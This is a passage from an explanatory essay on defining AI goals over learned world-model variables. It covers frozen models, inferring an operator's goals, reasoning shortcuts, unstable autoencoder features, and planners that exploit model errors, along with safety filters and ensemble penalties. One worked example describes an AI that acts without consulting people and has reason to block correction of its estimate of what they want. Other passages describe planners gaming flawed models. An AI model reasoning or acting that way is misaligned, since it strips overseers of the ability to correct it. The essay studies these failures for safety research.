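But nobody can find information that the model doesn't contain. In the two-state cold store, a box that spoiled on the loading dock and then cooled down counts as "cold", just like a box that never left the store. Any function $f$ gives the same answer for both boxes, so the designers can't express the difference in the goal, and holding the model fixed doesn't add the missing variable.

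Sometimes the information is present in the model but spread over several variables, as in the depression example. Designers could define depression as a combination of low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but they would have to decide how much weight to give each symptom, and different weights might favour different treatments.

A model may also contain too many candidates. Suppose a larger model of the cold store has three variables that could stand for "the vaccine is usable": the current temperature of the boxes, their total exposure to heat since manufacture, and whether an inspector will approve the batch. In the records of 1,000 batches, all three agree for 990. A planner could still make them disagree by chilling a spoiled batch to satisfy a goal about current temperature, or by misleading the inspector to satisfy a goal about approval. Freezing the model preserves the designers'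 choice of variable even if that choice is wrong. To choose well, they need to test cases in which the candidates disagree and somebody knows whether the vaccine is usable.

Freezing the world model also fixes only the AI's variable, not the human concept it is meant to represent. If researchers discover that light damages the vaccine, people will change their idea of what makes it usable. The frozen goal will still refer to heat, however carefully the designers chose the variable.

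### Searching the model for the operator's goal

If designers had a mathematical definition of what it means to have a goal, they could search the model for a representation of a person and calculate what that person wants, instead of choosing a variable by hand. Three researchers working under Wentworth proposed such a method in *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022). They assume that the first AI with general abilities will resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned world model, but will have a much larger model and a more capable search. For simplicity, they consider the values of only one person, the operator.

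The method has four steps:

1. Developers train a world model only to predict observations.
2. While it trains, they run two programs on it. The "Agentometer" looks for computations that act like agents, and the operator-recognition program picks out those that resemble the operator. Together they produce a probability distribution over the policies the operator might be following.
3. A program called the "Utiliscope" converts this into a probability distribution over the operator's possible utility functions. Each of these functions assigns a score to a sequence of the model's latent states.
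4. Once the estimate is good enough, developers attach a hand-written search procedure that chooses the actions with the highest-scoring predicted results.

The calculation relies on a measure of intelligence, which asks how rarely a random policy would do at least as well as the operator's. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, the measure is

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \zeta}\,U(\pi,e) \le \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \zeta}\,U(\pi',e)\Big]$$

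where $\xi$ is a distribution over policies and $\zeta$ a distribution over possible worlds $e$. Suppose the operator is the manager of the cold store. If one random policy in 1,024 would keep the stock cold at least as well as the manager does, then $g = 10$.

The Utiliscope combines this measure with a preference for simple utility functions. If $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$, and $M$ is the world model, then

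$$P(U \mid M) \propto \sum_\pi P(\pi \mid M)\, 2^{g(\pi \mid U)}\, 2^{-K(U)}$$

A utility function is more probable if the operator is unusually good at satisfying it, and each extra bit in its definition halves its probability. This weights the two terms equally, but the researchers expect a different balance to work best and would look for it by experiment.

Citing work by Stuart Armstrong, a reader objected that simplicity isn't enough to separate people's goals from their mistakes. Someone who wants cold stock and is good at getting it behaves just like someone who wants warm stock and always fails. One of the researchers replied that the method breaks the tie by favouring more intelligent agents. In the example, at least 1,023 out of 1,024 random policies would warm the stock as well as the manager does, so $g$ for the goal of warm stock is almost zero. If the two goals are equally simple,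 the goal of cold stock is about 1,000 times as probable.

This works only if people are reasonably good at getting what they value. The researchers expect the method to treat most irrational behaviour as a lack of skill, because the alternative is a utility function with many complicated exceptions. They concede that people might be so bad at pursuing their values that the method finds a simple goal they would reject. They think this is less likely but say it needs testing.

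The calculation can also favour a goal that fits the operator's behaviour too closely. Suppose the manager makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and random policies decide by coin flips. The goal "make exactly the decisions this manager makes" then has $g = 1{,}000$. If a 600-bit program can reproduce the decisions, this goal has a weight of about $2^{400}$. A 20-bit goal of keeping the stock cold, with $g = 300$, has a weight of only $2^{280}$. The method would therefore favour the goal of making these particular decisions, as if the manager did not care about the vaccine. The researchers suggest that it might help to treat very high values of $g$ as less probable, since people are capable but imperfect.

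Their preference for simpler goals brings back the pointers problem in another form. Suppose the manager could be pursuing either cold stock, with $g = 10$ and a 20-bit definition, or a log full of low readings, with $g = 8$ and an 18-bit definition. Both goals have a weight of $2^{-10}$. If the model represents the stock less directly, so that "cold stock" takes 25 bits to define, the goal about the log becomes 32 times as probable as the goal about the stock, even though the manager hasn't changed. The researchers warn that an unfamiliar ontology combined with a preference for simplicity could lead the Utiliscope to strange utility functions.

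They have other doubts about the method:

- The Agentometer might give higher scores to chess programs, thermometers or evolution than to people, because these have simpler goals and may be better at achieving them.
- It is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural network. The method also has to replace the operator's policy with random ones inside the model. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory from which the researchers took their measure of intelligence, solves this mathematically, but they don't know how to put the solution into practice.
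- Learned parts of the system might develop goals of their own. One of the three researchers came to regard this as the main problem with the approach.

Another reader asked why developers couldn't just look at which part of the model becomes active when the AI talks to the operator. A researcher answered that a very advanced AI might represent people in a form nobody would recognise. The measure of intelligence should still work because it depends on how well a computation achieves goals rather than on its structure. The researchers have tried the calculation only on a simple example with a few possible goals, policies and environments. There is little sign that anyone has continued the work. The last recorded link from another post to *Finding Goals in the World Model* dates from November 2022, although posts were still linking to Wentworth's original argument in August 2026.

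Charlie Steiner, who has written about how AI systems might model human preferences, raised a different objection in the comments. He thinks an AI should model people in the way they want to be modelled. For example, a smoker might want an AI to treat smoking as an addiction and not as evidence of what they value. So the most accurate model of the world might be best for planning, while a different model is better for interpreting people. Steiner would use what the AI learns about people's preferences to help choose how it models them, but he had not worked out a formal method.

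The world model in this method is meant to keep learning, because the researchers expect the estimate of the operator's goal to improve with it. The utility functions refer to latent states, so the Utiliscope has to update the functions as those states change. Developers could instead run the search once on a frozen model and examine the result before using it, but any mistake they missed would then remain in the goal.

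Fixing an estimate of what people want can also remove an agent's reason to ask them. A reader gave an example in which an AI considers putting everyone into a permanent state of artificial pleasure. In a simplified version, it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people want this. The action is worth 100 if they do and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. The expected values are

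- acting immediately: $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 100 = 20$
- asking first, if the goal is what people actually want: $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0 = 60$
- asking first, if the goal is the current estimate: $0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 0 = 12$

In the last case, the action scores 20 whatever people answer, so asking only creates a 40 per cent chance of losing that score. The AI would act without asking and would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting its estimate.

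Designers could instead include "what people want" in the model as a latent variable and define the frozen goal over its true value. People's answers would then be evidence about that variable, and asking would be worth 60. But the designers would first have to find a variable that stands for what people want, not just what they say when asked.

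## Testing whether a named variable means what its name says

Designers who choose a variable to stand for something people value still need evidence that it responds to that thing. A network's output labelled "pedestrian" can respond to something else and still pass every ordinary test. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives correct answers that obey its rules but its concepts have unintended meanings.

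They mainly study neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network called the concept extractor converts an input, such as an image, into named concepts. Rules written by people then turn the concepts into an answer, called the label. Developers usually train the system on labels alone because annotating concepts is expensive. Training therefore constrains the concepts only by requiring the rules to produce the right labels from them. A goal defined over a learned encoder's variables has a similar structure, since people write the formula and a network determines what its terms refer to.

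### Pedestrians and red lights

In the review's main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light; otherwise it may go. The table shows three extractors the car could learn.

| Actual scene | Correct action | Correct extractor | Swapped extractor | Merged extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | neither | neither |
| Red light only | stop | red light | pedestrian | red light |
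| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Both | stop | both | both | red light |

All three extractors lead to the correct action in every scene, so testing the car's actions can't distinguish them. They differ when someone reuses the extractor in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps out where there is no red light, the swapped and merged extractors both output "red light" alone, and the ambulance drives on. A formal verifier wouldn't catch this, because it would prove things about the "pedestrian" variable and not about actual pedestrians.

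The number of shortcuts can be calculated before any training. Let $g$ be the actual contents of a scene, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the extractor outputs, and $\beta$ the rules. The number of assignments that fit the training labels is

$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. There are four scenes and four possible descriptions of each, which makes $4^4 = 256$ assignments. The empty scene must keep its correct description, but each of the other three can have any of the three descriptions that imply stopping:

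$$N = 1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

One of these assignments is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. More pictures of the same four scenes don't reduce $N$. If the training data never include a pedestrian and a red light together, that scene can have any description, and $N$ rises to 36. A version of the example with green lights has eight combinations, seven of which imply stopping, so $7^7 = 823{,}543$ assignments fit.

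### What trained systems learn

A large $N$ doesn't prove that a network will learn a shortcut, since training may favour the correct assignment. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) tested this with three training methods. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with every pair included in the training data. Among models that predicted the sums almost perfectly, 83 to 100 per cent had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. The share fell to zero when the researchers made the network process each digit separately, which prevented it from mixing up the two images.

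Processing the digits separately did not ensure that the network identified them correctly when the data left out some combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd, a harder version of the task, includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd digits. Suppose the training pairs include 0 with 6 and 2 with 8. A network that reads both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, gets both sums right.

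The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), it has 16,000 training frames annotated for 21 concepts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The digit results are for a method called semantic loss, and the driving results are for one called DeepProbLog.

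| Task and training | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, sums | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| A few digit pairs, sums only | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| The same pairs, products only | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| The same pairs, sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| BDD-OIA, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| BDD-OIA, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In BDD-OIA, concept labels made the concepts much better but the predicted actions slightly worse. A developer choosing between the two systems by their driving decisions would pick the one with the worse concepts. Averages can also hide a serious error. The system trained only on products had a concept score of 76.1 but misidentified one of the digits every time.

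Agents can learn shortcuts too. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door. The reward depends on collecting both, in either order, so the agent may learn the two concepts the wrong way round. This doesn't hurt its performance in the game, but it can cause mistakes when developers reuse the concepts for other tasks.

### When correct answers guarantee correct concepts

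The simplest guarantee applies when each label can come from only one combination of concepts. If two yes-or-no concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ determine the label $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so anyone who knows the label can work out both concepts. The guarantee does not apply to the rule "stop if either is present", which gives the same label for three combinations.

A more general theorem covers systems whose rules allow several combinations of concepts for some labels. It assumes that each input determines its true concepts, that these determine the label, and that the labels obey the rules. The correct assignment must also be the only one that fits ($N = 1$). If two sets of concepts imply different labels, a mixture of them must make the system less confident in a label than the better of the two sets would. Under these conditions, any system that fits the labels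 as well as possible has the correct concepts on the kinds of input it was trained on.

Real systems have limited data and make some mistakes. For tasks that apply the same extractor to $k$ separate objects, such as two digits, the review gives a bound of the form

$$\text{concept error} \le c \times (\text{label error})^{1/k}$$

where $c$ is a constant. With two digits, a label error of 1 per cent allows a concept error of about 10 per cent times $c$. The bound requires that $k$ copies of one concept never give the same label as $k$ copies of another. Addition satisfies this because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on are all different. A rule that only checks whether two bits differ doesn't, because two zeros and two ones give the same answer, and a network can exchange 0 and 1 throughout. MNIST-EvenOdd shows that the rule alone isn't enough if the training data leave out important combinations.

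Developers can check for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many a task allows, assuming the extractor processes each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and its method can certify that a task has none. Both require explicit rules and a list of the true concepts, which nobody has for a large learned world model. If the system learns its rules as well as its concepts, there can be many more shortcuts, because an error in one can compensate for an error in the other.

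### How well the remedies work

A second task helps if it separates concepts that the first one doesn't separate. Suppose the car also trains on emergency driving, where it must stop only for pedestrians. A red light with no pedestrian is now the only scene where the car should stop in normal driving but go in an emergency. The two scenes with a pedestrian still require the same actions as each other in both tasks, so $N$ falls from 27 to $1 \times 1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$. All four assignments get "pedestrian" right, but three of them may misreport the traffic light when a pedestrian is present. That would be good enough for a goal about pedestrians, but not for one about traffic lights.

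Concept labels address the problem directly, but a few of them may not be enough. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, labelling only some of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd left the concept score at 21.5 or below for all three methods. Also encouraging the network to use a wide range of concepts raised the score to 98.6 for one method, 88.0 for another and 41.5 for the third.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, got better results with fewer labels. Their system classifies an image by how close it is, in a learned space, to labelled examples of each concept. With one labelled image per digit, this method raised DeepProbLog's concept score on MNIST-EvenOdd from 4 to 96. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images and more than 150 altered copies reached only 55. In a task with coloured shapes, the new method scored 94 when every concept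 had a labelled example, 65 when one had none and 42 when two had none.

The method helped much less with real driving scenes. With 126 labelled images, the concept score on BDD-OIA rose from 8 to 16, but the results varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance. The baseline is lower than in the 2023 experiments because the set-up was different. The method relies on images of the same concept forming a cluster, which is easier with digits than with street scenes.

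Another approach requires the system to reconstruct its input from its concepts. This should prevent merging, since a network that reads both 0 and 6 as 3 can't reconstruct both digits from the same concept. But it doesn't prevent swapping, and *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives an example of a system that reconstructs the digits but has the wrong concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone left the concept score at 0.1 or below for all three methods.

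Developers can also look for unreliable concepts with a method called bears, which trains several extractors on the same labels and encourages them to use different concepts. If one outputs "red light" for a pedestrian and another outputs "pedestrian", their average is uncertain, so developers know which concepts need labels. If the existing labels fully determine a concept, the extractors' outputs match. Marconato and colleagues say that 5 to 10 extractors are enough in practice, and that a single ordinary system tends to be confident even about concepts it has learned wrongly.

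Letting the system learn its own concepts and naming them afterwards works for the swapped extractor, because people can exchange the two labels, but not for the merged one, which has lost the distinction. Large models trained on images and captions may have fewer problems with colours and shapes, since they need to distinguish these to match so many captions. However, the review cites recent evidence that such models still misidentify some basic visual concepts.

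### Why observations alone are not enough

A world model that learns only by predicting observations has no labels at all, and many different sets of latent variables can fit its data equally well. Suppose the temperature $t$ and humidity $h$ of a cold store are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. All the sensor readings depend on these two variables. Now define

$$u = \frac{t+h}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{t-h}{\sqrt{2}}$$

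The new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curves. Since we can calculate $t$ and $h$ from $u$ and $v$, a model that uses $u$ and $v$ can predict the same readings with the same probabilities. No amount of data will show which pair is right. But a goal of lowering the first variable would mean cooling the store in one model and some mixture of cooling and drying it in the other. The same problem affects other independent, continuous variables, because a model can rescale each one to a bell curve before mixing them.

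Something has to be added to the observations. Marconato and colleagues list several assumptions under which researchers have proved that the variables can be recovered:

- The model also has access to another quantity, such as the date, that affects how the latent variables behave.
- Each latent variable is linked to only a few other quantities, or some observations depend on just one latent variable.
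- The model sees several views of the same situation, or has weak supervision about the variables.
- The observations depend on the latent variables in a restricted way.

Interventions can provide the missing information too. If an engineer warms the store without changing its humidity, $t$ changes alone, but both $u$ and $v$ change. A learner that knows the engineer changed only one variable can therefore reject $u$ and $v$. People still have to tell it which of the remaining variables is called "temperature" and which direction is warmer.

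Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents also relies on an added condition, that each part of the world alone determines the variable. Designers can use these results to decide what to look for, but the results don't guarantee that a large network satisfies the assumptions.

### Whether interpretability tools find stable variables

Large networks rarely come with named variables, so researchers look for them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of "features" and reconstructs another network's internal activity from a few of them at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. If the features were the network's own variables, retraining the autoencoder should produce the same features.

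In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30 per cent were shared. They found the same problem in two other language models and concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up the network's activity, not a definitive list of what it uses.

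The share of features that match between training runs depends heavily on the definition of a match and on the settings. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable at a sparsity setting of 64, 56 per cent at 128, and almost none at 256. It also found that statistics from a single training run can rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time, so developers may not have to repeat the training to find the doubtful ones.

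*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results about what the tools recover. The stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. Many of the unstable ones respond to rare details of wording. In a simplified model, repeated runs found the same group of dimensions but divided it into features differently, much as the cold store readings fit $t$ and $h$ as well as they fit $u$ and $v$.

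Freezing the network may not be enough to pin a goal. If designers define the goal over a feature, they must also freeze the autoencoder that produces it, and an autoencoder trained from different starting values might not have contained that feature. Choosing stable features, which appear across training runs, makes the goal less arbitrary but doesn't guarantee that the features have the right meaning, because every run could find the same feature that merges pedestrians with red lights.

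### Testing before the freeze

Developers need to test the variable before the freeze, because freezing would preserve a wrong meaning too. They could correct the swapped extractor by training it on emergency driving, but only before the freeze.

As with the candidate variables for usable vaccine, the informative scenes are those where the possible meanings come apart. Suppose a variable is wrong in 5 per cent of scenes that contain a pedestrian but no red light. The chance that it passes 59 such scenes in a row is

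$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$$

so 59 correct results are reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. If only one scene in a hundred is of this kind, developers who test on ordinary footage will need about 5,900 scenes to get the same evidence. Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 of the informative scenes. People have to label the pedestrians in all of them, because the car's actions don't reveal the mistake.

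If the evidence remains mixed, designers can leave the variable out of the goal or keep several extractors and require a condition to hold for all of them. An ambulance with both the correct and the swapped extractor could proceed only if neither outputs "pedestrian". It would stop for every pedestrian, but also at every red light, so the emergency rule would have no benefit. This protection works only if at least one extractor is right. The test results also apply only to scenes like those in the test, and a planner that searches for high-scoring outcomes may bring about very different scenes.

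## How a strong planner exploits errors in a fixed model

Suppose the tests succeed, and "cold" in the model does mean that the vaccine is cold. The planner still has to predict which actions will keep it cold, and some predictions will be wrong. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose score is too high because of a wrong prediction.

### Why the winning plan is overrated

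Let $U_i$ be the true value of plan $i$, and let $\hat U_i = U_i + e_i$ be the value the model predicts. Suppose the errors $e_i$ average zero, so the model is neither optimistic nor pessimistic about plans in general. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat U_i\big] \ge \max_i U_i$$

The truly best plan's score is right on average, and the winning score is always at least as high. It is higher whenever an error raises a worse plan's score above the best plan's. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, a term that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

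In the simplest case, every plan is truly worth 0 and the errors in the plans' scores are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The highest score then averages about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100, and 3.9 among 10,000. The whole score is error, so searching more plans raises the highest score without improving the outcome.

If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winning plan's score reflects its true value. The top-scoring plan out of 100 scores about 3.5 and has a true value of 1.8, while the top-scoring plan out of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and has a true value of 2.7. In this case, a stronger planner finds a better plan, although the score overstates that plan's true value by more.

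That changes if a few errors are very large. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a disaster that the model rates above everything else. A planner that considers 10 plans has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan and therefore choosing it. With 100 plans the chance is about 10 per cent, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain.

The winning plan's score is also poor evidence that the plan is good. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) looked at 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to choose a policy. All but two used a fitted model to estimate the chosen policy's benefits, and the paper shows that this practice can yield estimates of large benefits that don't exist.

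### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Write $J$ for a policy's true value and $\hat J$ for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

For a world with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that almost every imperfect model has such a pair if the agent can choose any policy based on the current state. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. But the proof only establishes that a reversal exists. The reversal could be tiny, and a planner might never find it.

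A second result limits the size of the reversals. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error the model makes about the probability of any event one step ahead, in any state and for any action. Then the model can't favour the wrong policy by more than $\varepsilon$ when the right one is really better by more than $\varepsilon$, provided the agent looks no further ahead than

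$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

steps. (This is an "effective" horizon, which depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future.) With $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 0.01 allows 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning ten times as far therefore requires about a hundred times the accuracy. This is a worst case, and many models will do better. However, $\delta$ covers every state and action, including ones nobody has tested, so ordinary test results can't show that it is small.

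### A frozen model repeats its mistakes

Suppose the cold-store model gives strong cooling a 0.99 chance of keeping the stock cold, but ice on the coils reduces the true chance to 0.90. Moderate cooling has a 0.95 chance, as the model predicts. A learning controller would choose strong cooling at first. After 100 decisions, inspections would show about ten failures instead of the predicted one, and the controller would lower its estimate and switch to moderate cooling. The frozen controller keeps choosing strong cooling, which causes about five more failures in every 100 decisions than moderate cooling would.

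Learning is better at correcting overestimates of a plan's value than underestimates, because an agent that acts on an overestimate collects evidence against it but may never try a plan it underestimates. With a fixed model, the agent can't learn to correct the overestimates behind the optimizer's curse.

Learning comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible. A frozen agent can also recover from some errors by observing the result of each action and planning again, as the robots with frozen encoders do. The observations update its estimate of the current state, but they don't correct the model's error about what strong cooling does.

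### A controller that learned to beat the model

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration of the problem in a 2018 paper also called *World Models*. They used a level of the video game Doom in which the player tries to survive fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

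They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train an encoder, which reduces each image to 64 numbers, and a transition model, which predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. They then froze both and trained a small 1,088-parameter controller entirely inside the transition model.

In early experiments, the controller's movements stopped the model's monsters from firing at all in some games. In others, they made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually lead to states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also had access to the model's hidden memory, which made the errors easier to find.

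Their remedy was to add noise. The model assigns probabilities to several possible futures, and a "temperature" setting controls how randomly it samples from them. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the scores at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
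| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so a controller can get a nearly perfect score in the model without learning anything. Raising the temperature adds noise, which makes it harder to rely on a precise error, but too much noise makes the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by trying the controllers in the real game. Designers couldn't safely test an agent this way if its first failure would be serious.

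Later researchers mainly made two changes. Agents in the Dreamer family alternate between training inside the model and collecting new experience to retrain it, as Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed for harder tasks. Other methods penalise uncertainty. MOReL, for example, treats any transition whose predicted outcome is too uncertain as leading to a dead end, so the agent learns to avoid it. Uncertainty penalties can still be used with a fixed model, but the Dreamer approach can't, because it requires retraining the model.

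### When a longer search gives a worse plan

The same problem affects current robot planners. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested DINO-WM on getting through a door in a wall. The planner ran its usual cross-entropy search for 30 rounds of 300 action sequences each. After every round, Tian and colleagues carried out its current plan in the simulator.

The planner's success rate on 148 problems rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. Among the problems that the planner had solved at some point, its final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52 per cent of them.

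The failures came from a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent. Its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same mistake. The planner then found actions that the model predicted would end exactly at the goal but that were actually too large.

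Differences in predicted cost became less informative as the search went on. On average, 85 per cent of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44 per cent was real after 20.

This doesn't happen in every setup. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent, and zero in two of them. Replanning can also hide the problem in benchmarks. The standard test for DINO-WM's wall task stops each search after 10 rounds, and the success rate reaches 88 per cent with a second plan.

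### Safety filters over latent states

Designers can also leave the planner as it is and block its dangerous actions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter inside a frozen world model. People label images that show a failure, such as a spill, and a classifier learns a function $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the latent state $z$ is a failure. The filter then uses the model to look for states from which failure is unavoidable:

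$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state. If $V(z)$ is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its value. If the value is too low, a backup policy takes over. This is closer to a hard constraint than to a cost that the planner can trade against its task.

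In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Its training penalised toppling them, but it still did so in 36 per cent of 50 trials. With the filter, the rate fell to 20 per cent.

Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed deliberate spills. A poorly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials on its own and in four of 15 with the filter, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think the encoder recognised these as similar bags, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the model's predictions were wrong even though its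 representation of the bag was stable.

Some of the errors were pessimistic. When the model of a simulated car was trained without any right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the only escape was to turn right. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the same kind of filter adjustable in use by treating latent states as failures if they are similar enough to a constraint the user supplies.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, studied hazards missing from the training data. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a dangerous area. When the model had to predict such an entry, it moved the car instantly to a safe place, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's model made fireballs vanish. The plain filter would have approved the action.

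Their version, UNISafe, has several networks predict the next latent state and measures how much the predictions differ. It treats a state as a failure if the difference exceeds a threshold, so the backup policy also steers away from unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues set the threshold so that the difference stays below it for most of a set of familiar recordings kept out of training. This limits false alarms, but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect every danger.

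They tested the filters in 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last version also reacts to ordinary randomness, which more data wouldn't remove. It fails slightly less often but leaves many more tasks unfinished. On a real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the plain filter did.

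Neither filter comes with a guarantee about the real robot. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites evidence that such filters fail when the latent state omits information that matters for safety.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Several models can also guide the planner itself. If $\bar U(a)$ is the average score that an ensemble of models gives plan $a$, and $s(a)$ is the spread of their scores, a conservative planner maximises

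$$\bar U(a) - \lambda\, s(a)$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the planner more cautious. This works if the models make different mistakes. With five models and independent errors, the best of 10,000 worthless plans has an average score of about 1.7 instead of 3.9, even before the penalty. But if the models share half of the error variance, the score is about 3.0, and adding models can't reduce it below 2.7. The penalty doesn't remove the shared errors either, because they produce no disagreement between the models.

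Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble of five predictors on the wall task. Penalising disagreement between them raised the success rate from 39 to 61 per cent. The incorrect positions in the training data may explain why it didn't rise further, since predictors trained on the same errors will often make the same wrong prediction.

A shared ontology makes this worse. Suppose five models of the cold store have only the states "warm" and "cold", and all of them count frozen vaccine as cold. Their predictions will agree almost perfectly that maximum cooling is safe, although freezing can ruin the vaccine. UNISafe's networks also share an encoder, so a hazard that the encoder doesn't register can't cause their predictions to differ. Models with different encoders, training data and variables would be less likely to fail together, but designers would have to define the goal over each model's variables.

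### Familiar states and weaker search

Whether designers can keep the agent close to familiar states depends on what they compare with the training data. Tian and colleagues tested whether several measures of novelty could tell failed plans from successful ones. Given one failed plan and one successful plan, the best measure based on the model's predictions identified the failure 56 per cent of the time on the wall task and 63 per cent of the time on a task with a robot arm and a cube. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked normal, including the ones that would fail.

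Similarly, in Seo and colleagues' tests with a simulated car, a filter that judged only the predicted state recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states. A filter that judged the current state and action together recognised 87 per cent, and UNISafe recognised 95 per cent. Seo and colleagues warn, however, that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. Strictly requiring plans to stay near the training data would also rule out good plans that nobody has recorded.

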